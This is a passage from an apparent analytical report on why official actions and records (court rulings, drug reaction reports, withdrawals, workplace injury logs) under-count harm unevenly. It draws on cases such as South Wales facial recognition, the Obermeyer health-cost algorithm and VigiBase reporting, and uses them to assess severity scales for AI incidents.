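That condition is hard to meet, because the response probability would have to be equal across countries, years, groups of people and kinds of harm. When it isn't, the ratio between two recorded counts is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the response probabilities. B's true count is 4 times A's and its response probability is 0.03 times A's, so its recorded count is 0.12 times A's. Someone who sees only the 0.12 can't work out how much of it comes from harm and how much from institutions. This is called differential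 under-counting: the record misses a larger share of cases in some places or groups than in others.

Dividing the six recorded harms by r, which is 0.0015, gives back the total of 4,000. But r is the share of all severe harms that have an official action, so calculating it directly requires already knowing that total.

A precise estimate of r from elsewhere could still help, but when r is near zero, small errors in it greatly change the estimated number of harms. If researchers knew only that B's r was between 0.001 and 0.01, six recorded harms could reflect anywhere from 600 to 6,000 real ones. Country A's 1,000 falls inside that range, so they still couldn't say which country had more. A recorded count of zero is a worse problem, because dividing it by any r still gives zero. With B's r of 0.0015, a country with 400 severe harms has about a 55% chance of recording none.

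Correcting for r requires a measure of harm that is independent of the authority, such as a survey, an audit of the AI system, or an estimate of missing cases from overlapping records. Without one, the corrected figure for harm rests on a guess about institutions.

### Live facial recognition in South Wales

The definition of r includes a period of time because official action can take years. A British case shows how this delay affects a grade. Live facial recognition compares faces in a camera feed with a police watchlist. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), South Wales Police used it on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The software deleted a face almost immediately unless it matched someone on the list. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had been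 near the cameras twice and challenged the force in court.

Suppose a severity scale put an incident in its upper levels if, and only if, a court had found the use of the AI system unlawful. At the end of 2017, no court had ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, so the deployments would have had a low grade. The grade would have stayed low on 4 September 2019, when the High Court dismissed Bridges's claim on all grounds. It would have risen on 11 August 2020, when the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds, even though what had happened to the people in front of the cameras in 2017 and 2018 was the same.

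The 2019 ruling could have misled a grader more than the silence before it, because it looked final but lasted only eleven months. The delay would also have affected annual totals. If a database files incidents under the year they happened, its total for 2017 would have risen in 2020. Its most recent years will always look safer than they were, because some of their incidents haven't been ruled on yet. Filing incidents under the year of the ruling would instead make 2020 look worse because of deployments from years earlier.

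Even the final ruling is a poor guide to severity. The Court of Appeal objected mainly to the rules around the technology, which left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also written an inadequate data protection assessment and had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. But Bridges lost on the question closest to severity, because the judges held that the use was proportionate. They called the impact on Bridges negligible and said that a slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

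That last point conflicts with how severity scales normally work, since they count how many people an incident affected. Half a million scans might deserve a higher grade than one. But that argument depends on the number of faces scanned and on what a scan does to a person, so its strength would be the same if Bridges had lost the appeal.

Summaries of the ruling also differ. The headline of SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020) gives the point on which the police succeeded. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications*, by MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, describes the same use as unlawful and a violation of the right to non-discrimination. On discrimination, the judges found only that the police had breached a duty to look into possible bias, which they described as a duty "of process and not outcome", and they noted that there was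 no clear evidence of bias in the software. A grader could therefore have recorded either a proportionate use of technology or a case of discrimination, depending on which summary they relied on.

The dispute over bias was hard to settle because a denominator was missing, much like the one that makes r hard to estimate. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. White north Europeans made up 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the false ones, so the officer concluded that there was no sign of ethnic bias. The Court of Appeal did not accept this, because nobody knew who had walked past without causing an alert. Everyone else accounted for 1.5% of the false alerts. If they were also 1.5% of the crowd, the false-alert rates were equal, but if they were 15% of it, the software wrongly flagged them far less often than white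 north Europeans. The police could not find out, because the software had deleted the faces that caused no alert to protect privacy.

The case also shows that a ruling depends on someone knowing about the harm and being able to bring a claim. The judges thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned never knew about it, and those people could not have complained. Bridges was a campaigner supported by Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. MacLaren and colleagues point to the costs, expertise and burden of going to court, which few passers-by would take on over a deleted scan.

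A later case in London shows how grades based on rulings can rank two incidents in the wrong order. In February 2024, a Metropolitan Police facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court upheld the force's facial recognition policy, which had clearer rules than the one in South Wales. The force had adopted that policy seven months after the stop. The claimants did not challenge its proportionality, so the court did not need to weigh how badly the stop had affected Thompson.

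In the South Wales case, no officer ever spoke to Bridges about a match. A scale based on rulings would still rate that case high and the London one low, because the police in London had better written rules. That order may change, since Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow.

The response probability for this technology may soon change as well. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, promises a specific law and an independent watchdog that could seek court injunctions against police forces. The government is also paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced plans for a first deployment, in Bath, with equipment and expertise from South Wales Police. More vans could mean more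 people wrongly stopped, and a new watchdog could mean more official actions for each of them. If official actions increase over the next few years, it won't be possible to tell from the total alone whether the police wrongly stopped more people or each wrongful stop led to more official actions.

### Health spending in place of illness

The two-country example is invented and the police cases are only two incidents, so neither shows how large the error from an institutional proxy can be in practice. The best-known measurement of such an error comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted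 each patient's costs, because sicker people generally cost more and insurance claims record costs well.

Medical spending depends on illness, but also on whether a patient gets to a doctor and what the doctor does, so it records an institutional response. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the gap.

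As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. To estimate the effect on who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

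The gap in spending was less than a quarter of the average white patient's annual cost of $7,540, far smaller than the 33-fold gap between Countries A and B. It had a large effect because the hospital selected only the top few per cent of patients, and a modest shift in scores there moves many people across the cut-off. A count of severe harms has a similar cut-off.

Checking whether the algorithm fairly predicted spending, its own proxy, did not reveal the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

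Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but corrected little of the error. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the sickest of them would have produced 26.9%. This gives reason to doubt that experienced reviewers will correct a biased grade when they see the details of a case, although the doctors were also dealing with eligibility rules and other constraints.

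Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions in the same way, each with a different target. In the version that predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. That rose to 21.0% when the target was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and to 26.7% when it was active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

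Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019) reported an investigation in response to the study. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes a letter in which New York officials told the insurer UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 124. A scale based on official action would have recorded nothing until after researchers with unusual access to a hospital's data had measured the harm. The patients could hardly have complained earlier, because they would have needed to compare their scores and illnesses with those of thousands of strangers.

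Researchers have since found related errors elsewhere. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) groups arrest records with missed diagnoses, because police attention affects arrest records much as access to care affects diagnoses. A diagnosis is more like an official action than spending is, because it is a yes-or-no finding that exists only if somebody looked. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. Each model selected 10% of participants for testing. Among non-white participants whose blood tests suggested unrecorded diabetes, the share found rose from 32% with training on diagnoses to 89% with training on measurements. The share did not change among white participants.

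Part of that improvement came from testing far more people. The second model selected 74% of the non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis for testing, while the first selected 26%, and only about 3% of those the second model selected had the condition. The blood measure may also run higher in South Asian and Black people than in other people with the same blood sugar, which would bias the measured data too. The jump from 32% to 89% therefore probably overstates how much the diagnoses had missed.

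*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, addresses this by setting conditions for any stand-in for clinical need. The stand-in must track need rather than use of care, and it must come from outside the model's training data. If no available measure meets both conditions, under the framework the evaluator cannot declare the model fair or unfair until someone finds one that does.

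## What do adverse drug reaction reports and drug withdrawals show?

Drug safety provides decades of evidence on how well reports and official actions measure harm. Doctors and patients have reported suspected drug reactions to national centres since the 1960s, and researchers have compared those reports with more thorough counts of the same reactions. In the typical comparison, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. Withdrawing a medicine from sale is the strongest action a drug regulator can take. Withdrawals are also a poor guide to harm, because countries often make different decisions about the same medicine.

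### From a reaction to VigiBase

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. Trials before approval usually include too few patients to reveal a rare reaction and often end before a slow one appears, so regulators also need reports from everyday use. The World Health Organization (WHO) started its international monitoring programme in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children.

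A spontaneous report is one that somebody makes voluntarily, not as part of a study. A patient or doctor who suspects a reaction can tell the manufacturer or the national pharmacovigilance centre. The national centre reviews the report and passes it to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase, WHO's global database (*Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*). Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase at the end of 2025, from a programme with more than 160 member countries.

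The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, sets the rules for these reports. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) requires a valid report to have at least a suspected reaction or similar observation, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Someone therefore has to connect the symptom with the medicine. A patient who attributes jaundice to a virus won't report it as a drug reaction. In the same way, Joseph might assume he had filled in a form wrongly.

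### Why a "serious" reaction is not the same as a "severe" one

Under the ICH definition, a reaction is serious if it results in death, puts the patient at risk of death when it occurs, "requires inpatient hospitalisation" or prolongs a hospital stay, causes persistent or significant disability, or is a birth defect. A sixth criterion covers other "important medical events" that might endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

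Drug regulators use "severe" to describe the intensity of a symptom. A severe headache that passes by evening is not serious. A fall in white blood cells can be serious even if the patient feels only slightly unwell. Severity in an AI incident scale is closer to the regulators' "serious" than to their "severe".

Most of the ICH criteria describe what happened to the patient, but hospitalisation is something an institution provides. If two people have the same stomach bleed, but one lives near a hospital and the other lives a day's travel away and can't pay, only the first may be admitted. Both cases should be classified the same way, because the criterion is whether the reaction "requires" hospitalisation. As with AI harms, though, a reporter can easily read "requires" as "received", and a trial protocol may define the criterion as an inpatient stay of any length.

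The other criteria reduce this problem. If the second patient dies at home or never fully recovers, the reaction counts as serious even without a hospital record. The "important medical event" criterion can also cover a patient who survives, and the guideline's examples include intensive treatment at home for an allergic narrowing of the airways. But applying that criterion requires medical judgement, so it is less likely to cover people who never see a doctor. The patients most likely to be left out are those who recover at home from a reaction that would have put them in hospital elsewhere.

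Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, hospitalisation was the most common outcome category in VigiBase. It appeared in 31.8% of the reports that gave an outcome, compared with 10.5% for death.

The master's thesis *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dhakal, 2025) studied VigiBase reports from 2010 to 2022. It grouped countries by an inequality-adjusted index of life expectancy, schooling and income.

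| Human development group | Reports marked serious | Reports of a death |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 39.7% | 5.3% |
| High | 44.5% | 3.5% |
| Medium | 23.9% | 1.5% |
| Low | 26.1% | 4.4% |

If access to hospitals affects the classification, the gap between rich and poor countries should be wider for serious reports than for deaths. That is true of the top and bottom groups, where the share of serious reports differs by a factor of 1.5 and the share of deaths by 1.2. But the medium group has the opposite pattern, and the high group has a larger share of serious reports than the very high group. Dhakal warns that countries may record and classify outcomes differently. The figures therefore don't establish that hospital access affects the classification, though they are compatible with it.

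### How many reactions have no report?

The usual reference on under-reporting is a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, which *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises. They collected 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies had looked for drug reactions more thoroughly, for example in hospitals or general practices, and checked how many had been reported. They gave 43 estimates of under-reporting, with a median of 94% and the middle half between 82% and 98%.

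That range is a bigger problem for comparisons than the median. If 82% of reactions go unreported in one place and 98% in another, 18 of every 100 reactions are recorded in the first and 2 in the second. Two places with the same number of reactions could therefore have a ninefold difference in reports. A quarter of the estimates are 82% or lower, and a quarter are 98% or higher.

People report grave reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is often fatal and hard to miss. Yet Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Patients with this condition normally go to hospital, so doctors must have seen most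 of these cases without reporting them. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. The gap shows how much reporting of even severe harms can vary between two wealthy countries, although a single centre may have unusually keen staff.

*Does the risk of hypersensitivity reactions to iopromide differ by sex* examined allergic-type reactions to iopromide, a dye that doctors inject before some scans. In four observational studies covering 152,233 patients, 0.62% had such a reaction. The rate in the manufacturer's safety database, which consists mostly of spontaneous reports, was 0.015%, about 41 times lower. Part of the gap arose because the study protocols standardised the recording of all adverse events. Despite the gap, both sources showed a similar pattern of small regional differences, with somewhat lower rates in Europe and higher ones in Asia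 and the United States.

Hazell and Shakir's figure has limits. The studies behind it are at least twenty years old and come from only 12 countries, and each study's rate depends on how hard its researchers looked. More recent reviews examine the causes of underreporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) examines why patients don't report, and *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) compares the obstacles health workers face in richer and poorer countries. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction.

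### Reporting rates in rich and poor countries

From 2000 to 2009, high-income countries sent VigiBase 3 to 613 reports per million people a year, while low-income countries sent 0 to 21, according to figures that Dhakal cites. In Dhakal's own data, the human development index accounted for about 46% of the variation in reporting rates between countries.

Medicines are unlikely to be that much more dangerous in rich countries. Dhakal also cites a review of hospital studies in which drug reactions caused a median of 6.3% of admissions in developed countries and 5.5% in developing ones. These figures leave out people who never reach a hospital, and poorer countries may also use fewer medicines per head. Even so, the two percentages are far closer together than the reporting rates of 613 and 21 per million.

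A more likely explanation is that many countries lack a working system. *Building functional and sustainable pharmacovigilance systems* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2024 only 15 low- and middle-income countries had reached the well-functioning level, the third of four on WHO's scale for medicines regulators. It lists too few trained staff, dependence on outside donors and unenforced rules among the common problems.

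National wealth doesn't fully explain how many reports a country files, though. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacovigilance Systems in Developing Countries* lists yearly totals that range from 50,000 reports in Thailand to zero in five countries. The five include Afghanistan and Rwanda, but also Qatar and Bahrain, which are rich. People in Qatar surely had drug reactions that year, despite the total of zero.

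Reporting can vary just as widely under a single regulator. The Saudi regulator received 492 reports per 100,000 people in the Asir region and 0.06 in Jazan, a roughly 8,000-fold difference (SFDA, 2026). Only 3 of Asir's approximately 10,900 reports were serious, and the medicines that appeared most often were routine treatments for cholesterol, blood pressure and diabetes. Ranking Saudi regions by their number of reports would mainly show where staff were in the habit of filing them.

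Growth in reporting can also look like growth in harm, but drug regulators know to treat it as probable progress. Ghana went from 13 reports per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). The Egyptian Drug Authority recorded 13,012 cases in 2021 and 39,767 in 2025, and it describes the rise as an increase in reporting activity.

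### When one country withdraws a drug and another keeps it

Withdrawals might follow harm more closely than reports do, because a withdrawal is a decision and a report records only a suspicion. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched WHO records, regulators' websites, reference books and journals for prescription medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn for safety reasons. Of the 462 they found, 43 were withdrawn worldwide, 240 in two or more countries but not everywhere, and 179 (39%) in only one country.

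Withdrawals were also slow. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was 6 years, and for a quarter of the products it was 15 years or more. Drugs launched after 1960 had a median of 3 years, but that figure makes recent regulators look faster than they were, because the data include withdrawals only up to 2013. A drug launched in 2000 could appear in the data only if it was withdrawn within 13 years.

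Here are the results by continent, without the 43 worldwide withdrawals:

| Continent | Countries | Products withdrawn | Products per country | Products per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 63 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Asia | 46 | 150 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| Australasia and Oceania | 11 | 32 | 2.9 | 1.07 |
| Europe | 50 | 309 | 6.2 | 0.42 |
| North America | 23 | 134 | 5.8 | 0.25 |
| South America | 12 | 65 | 5.4 | 0.17 |

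Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that withdrawal was significantly less likely in Africa, and point to weak regulators and poor monitoring. The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Africa and South America withdrew almost the same number of products. Africa's rate per country is much lower because it has 54 countries to South America's 12, and a product that ten African countries withdrew still counts only once. Asia has the lowest rate per person.

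A better measure would be the share of medicines on sale in each country that its regulator later withdrew. Onakpoya and colleagues couldn't calculate this because they had no data on where each product was approved. For the same reason, some of the 179 products withdrawn in only one country may never have been sold anywhere else. Differences in approval can't explain every difference in withdrawals, however. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* covers medicines that some countries have withdrawn and others list as essential.

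A hypothetical medicine causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 users each year and has 200,000 users in each of two countries, so each country has 20 cases a year. The first country withdraws the medicine after six years and 120 cases, while the second keeps it on sale for twelve years and has 240 cases. If the top level of a severity scale required a withdrawal, a grader would put the medicine at that level in the first country and lower down in the second, even though the withdrawal had limited the first country to half as many cases.

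Both regulators may have been right. Withdrawal depends on the balance between a medicine's benefits and its harms, so a country with no good alternative to a drug may reasonably keep it while a country that has one withdraws it. Withdrawal is therefore a poor measure of how many people a drug injured. Deaths were among the reasons for only 114 of the 462 withdrawals.

Under-reporting also affects withdrawal decisions. For 71% of the products, the best evidence available before the first withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients. That share fell to 35% for drugs launched between 2000 and 2008, but only 26 products were in that group. In a country where doctors report few reactions, the regulator has less domestic evidence to act on, although it can use evidence from abroad.

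### How warnings and lawsuits raise later counts

Official action can increase the number of reports that follow it. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes several ways attention changes reporting. In the "notoriety effect", people report a reaction more often once it is known. In the "spillover effect", they also start to report it for similar drugs. In the "Weber effect", reports may rise soon after a drug's launch and then fall as the drug becomes familiar.

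The extra reports may be accurate. A warning can help a doctor recognise a drug reaction that would otherwise have been put down to bad luck, much as the Chicago broadcast led hundreds of women to come forward about earlier police searches. The record for that drug becomes more complete, but comparisons with drugs that had no publicity become less reliable. In a severity scale with a response criterion, a warning could raise the grade both by meeting that criterion and by leading to reports of more victims.

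Lawsuits have a similar effect, mostly in rich countries. Lawyers filed 2.7% of VigiBase reports (about 459,000) in Dhakal's most developed group of countries and 0.01% (101) in the least developed. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that the share of lawyers' reports involving digestive system tumours was 4.9 percentage points larger after 2015, and they suggest that lawsuits over drugs that reduce stomach acid might explain the increase. The tumours that lawyers report may well be real, but the timing of the reports follows the lawsuits.

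### What the reporting odds ratio can correct

Pharmacovigilance researchers know that they can't count reactions from spontaneous reports, so they often compare proportions instead. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) shows whether a reaction makes up an unusually large part of one drug's reports:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

For a new drug and liver injury, a is the number of the drug's reports that mention liver injury and b is the number of its other reports. c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs. An ROR of 1 means that liver injury makes up the same share of the new drug's reports as of the other drugs' reports. *Selective oestrogen receptor modulators and Alzheimer´s disease* used the method to look for a link between a group of hormone-related drugs and dementia.

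The invented figures below start with all the reactions that happened and then apply different patterns of reporting.

| Share of reactions reported | New drug, liver (a) | New drug, other (b) | Other drugs, liver (c) | Other drugs, other (d) | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 2 |
| 6% throughout | 30 | 120 | 600 | 4,800 | 2 |
| 2% for the new drug, 6% for the rest | 10 | 40 | 600 | 4,800 | 2 |
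| 12% of liver injuries, 6% of other reactions | 60 | 120 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 2 |
| 6%, but 18% of the new drug's liver injuries | 90 | 120 | 600 | 4,800 | 6 |
| 6%, but 18% of the other drugs' liver injuries | 30 | 120 | 1,800 | 4,800 | 0.67 |

Under-reporting cancels out of the ROR when it affects all reports equally. It also cancels out when people under-report all reactions to one drug to the same degree, or when they report one kind of reaction more than others for every drug. The ROR is misleading when the chance of a report depends on the particular combination of drug and reaction. For example, a warning about the new drug and liver injury makes people more likely to report that combination, which triples the ROR in the fifth row with no change in the number of injuries.

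Publicity can also hide a problem, an effect researchers call masking. In the last row, a scandal has tripled reports of liver injury from older drugs, so the new drug looks safer than average even though its true ratio is still 2.

Under-reporting can hide a problem even when it cancels out of the ratio. If people reported only 0.6% of reactions, the ROR would still be 2, but it would be based on only three reports of liver injury with the new drug. Panajotovikj and Mestres, who used a closely related ratio, counted a signal only if it had at least five reports and was unlikely to be due to chance. By that rule, a country with so few reports would miss the problem.

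The ROR also doesn't reflect the total number of injuries. It is 2 whether the new drug injured 500 livers or 50,000, provided the other counts grow in proportion. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches* page therefore advises using the data to generate hypotheses but not to test them. A severity count requires data on how many people were hurt and how badly, which no ratio of reports can supply.

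### Active surveillance

To get those numbers, researchers use active surveillance, which means looking for reactions in a known group of patients instead of waiting for reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through its Sentinel system, in which insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the same search on them and return the results. The records show who received a drug and who later fell ill, so the FDA can calculate the rate of illness among patients on the drug and compare it with the rate among similar patients on another treatment.

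The comparison matters because even experts often can't tell what caused a single case. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. Investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those five patients had been taking a placebo.

Active surveillance can also measure what spontaneous reports miss, which gives an outside estimate of the response probability. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears by comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used. Such an estimate holds only for the product, place and period studied,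 and could be badly wrong after a safety warning.

Sentinel doesn't need anyone to file a report, but it still depends on institutions, since insurance claims and medical records leave out people who never see a doctor. Spending also depends on access to care, which made it a poor measure of illness in the hospital algorithm. Programmes that enrol patients when they start a medicine and then contact them directly can reach some of the people whom records miss, but they also need staff and money. In Dhakal's data, special monitoring of this general kind supplied 5.1% of reports in the medium development group and 0.12% in the low group. Dhakal attributes the higher figure largely to China's programmes.

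## What do workplace injury records show?

An employer who records a workplace injury may pay more for insurance or be inspected, whereas a doctor who reports a drug reaction loses little but time. The national injury survey in the United States relies on what employers record. Researchers who compared the survey with other lists of injuries in seven states estimated that the survey missed between about a quarter and two-thirds of the injuries that kept people off work for more than a few days.

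### When a US injury becomes recordable

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, requires many employers to keep a log of injuries and illnesses. *General recording criteria*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires them to record a work-related injury if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, a day or more away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, or medical treatment beyond first aid. Employers must also record a few diagnoses, such as cancer or a broken bone, even if none of these outcomes follows.

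"First aid" means only the 14 treatments on a fixed list. Closing a cut with a butterfly bandage is first aid, but closing it with stitches is medical treatment. The list includes massage but not physiotherapy. Who gives the treatment doesn't matter, so a bandage is still first aid when a surgeon puts it on.

Most of these criteria grade an injury by how people responded to it. The rule partly corrects for this by requiring employers to record a case when a doctor recommends treatment or rest, even if the worker refuses the treatment or comes to work anyway. This only helps workers who see a doctor, and when two doctors disagree, the employer may decide which recommendation is more authoritative.

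Days away from work are a common measure of how bad an injury was, but they also depend on whether the employer offers light duties instead and whether the worker can afford time off. Suppose two warehouse workers strain their backs equally badly and neither sees a doctor. One has paid sick leave and stays home for two weeks, while the other can't afford to lose the wages and works through the pain. Their employer should record 14 days away for the first worker and may record nothing for the second. Employers can also stop counting at 180 days, so the recorded total may be the same for someone who never works again and someone who was off for six months.

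Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, cite a study of an aircraft engine plant where 28.4% of 306 employees had lower back pain that interfered with their daily activities. Only 2.3% of the plant's workers lost work time to back pain in a year.

### Logs, claims and citations

Three kinds of record cover workplace injuries, and each has its own entry test.

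| Record | Who creates it | What puts a case in it | What it leaves out even when everyone follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's log | Employer | OSHA's recording criteria | The self-employed and many small firms |
| Workers' compensation claim | Worker, employer or insurer | State law, often with a minimum absence before wage payments start | The self-employed and, in many state databases, short absences |
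| Citation | Inspector | A breach of a safety or reporting rule | Injuries with no inspection or no breach |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys a sample of employers each year and bases the national figures on their logs. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for treatment and part of lost wages.

Employers often confuse the federal injury log with workers' compensation records. *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) describes interviews in four states in which many employers said they used their state's compensation rules to fill in the federal log. Many also left out temporary workers, although the firm that supervises them day to day is supposed to record their injuries.

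From 2002 to 2011, the national survey included only about 70% of the Washington State compensation claims that belonged in it. Researchers then asked 103 employers about 171 missing claims from 2012. Inaccurate logs explained 45% of them, and mistakes in filling in the survey explained another 15%. But 35% came from differences between the two systems, such as when an injury qualified for compensation but the employer didn't consider it a case with days away from work. The interviews weren't meant to be representative, but they suggest that studies matching claims to survey records count some cases as missing even though no one broke a rule.

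Of the three, citations are the closest to an official action in an AI severity scale, and data from Michigan allow them to be compared with a count of harm. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) combined employers' reports with hospital records and identified 2,887 workers hospitalised with acute work injuries from 2016 to 2018. Inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces, found 608 violations and imposed about $1 million in fines. That is 16 inspections for every 100 hospitalised workers. A scale that reserved its top level for injuries followed by a citation would have excluded roughly five in six of these cases from that level, even if every inspection had led to a citation.

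The share would probably have been lower without the researchers' hospital list, from which inspectors learned of injuries that employers hadn't reported. Inspectors also went only where the injury seemed to have a correctable cause. This is a sensible use of their time, since Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Compliance inspections of severe amputations* (2023) notes that agencies lack the resources to inspect every site. But it leaves out severe injuries caused by hazards that seem uncorrectable.

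### The filters between an injury and a record

Azaroff and colleagues explain the missing cases with a "filter" model, which they adapted from Australian research. The model follows the general path from harm to ruling for workplace injuries, and each filter is a partial barrier between one step and the next. They cite studies for each step.

| Filter | What stops cases | Workers it stops most | A finding |
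|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a supervisor | Fear of discipline or dismissal; prizes for injury-free periods | Temporary workers and people with insecure immigration status | Over 85% of 98 factory employees had a work-related problem, but under 5% had reported one |
| Taking time off | Lost pay; light duties | Low-paid and temporary workers without sick leave | 47% of recent immigrants to Massachusetts lived in families with incomes under $20,000 |
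| Getting medical care | Cost; no time; not knowing about compensation | Uninsured, low-paid and immigrant workers | 30% of 790 low-wage and immigrant workers in Chicago couldn't take a day off without risking their jobs |
| Recognising that work was the cause | Doctors with little training in occupational disease | People with slow diseases; immigrants who face language barriers | Doctors had asked only 2 of 14 patients with work-related asthma about their jobs |
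| Charging care to compensation | Higher premiums for employers; disputes with insurers | Immigrants; the self-employed have no cover | Insurers challenged or didn't answer 79% of claims in a study of 135 carpal tunnel patients |
| Entering the case in the log | Wish to avoid inspections; careless record-keeping | Workers in small firms, possibly | Sites unusually committed to safety record-keeping logged 61 of 101 recordable cases |
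| Filing with the state compensation agency | Partial wages; burden of proof | People with slow or disputed illnesses | 31% of 177 people with silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, had filed a claim |
| Reporting by a doctor | Doctors don't know the law or dislike the paperwork | Employees of small firms and people who use their own doctor | About 0.7% of Michigan doctors with a duty to report did so |
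| Entering hospital data | Missing fields | No particular group | 16.9% of 87,509 emergency records in Utah didn't show who paid |

A case can appear in some records without passing all nine filters. The log, for example, doesn't depend on a doctor filing a report with the state. Not all the filters favour better-off workers. Union members have more protection when they report an injury, but they are more likely to have good health insurance and may use it to avoid a compensation dispute. Among 1,185 mostly unionised car workers who hadn't claimed compensation for a strain injury, 36% said other insurance had paid.

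The log filter matters most for a severity scale because enforcement can make the filtering worse. At times, OSHA concentrated on employers with high recorded injury rates and offered exemptions from inspection to those with low ones. The threat of inspection gives employers a reason to record fewer injuries, whereas safety warnings about a drug tend to bring in more reports. In 1997, OSHA cited a plastics plant whose human resources manager had written private criteria under which an injury counted only if it required hospitalisation, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments.

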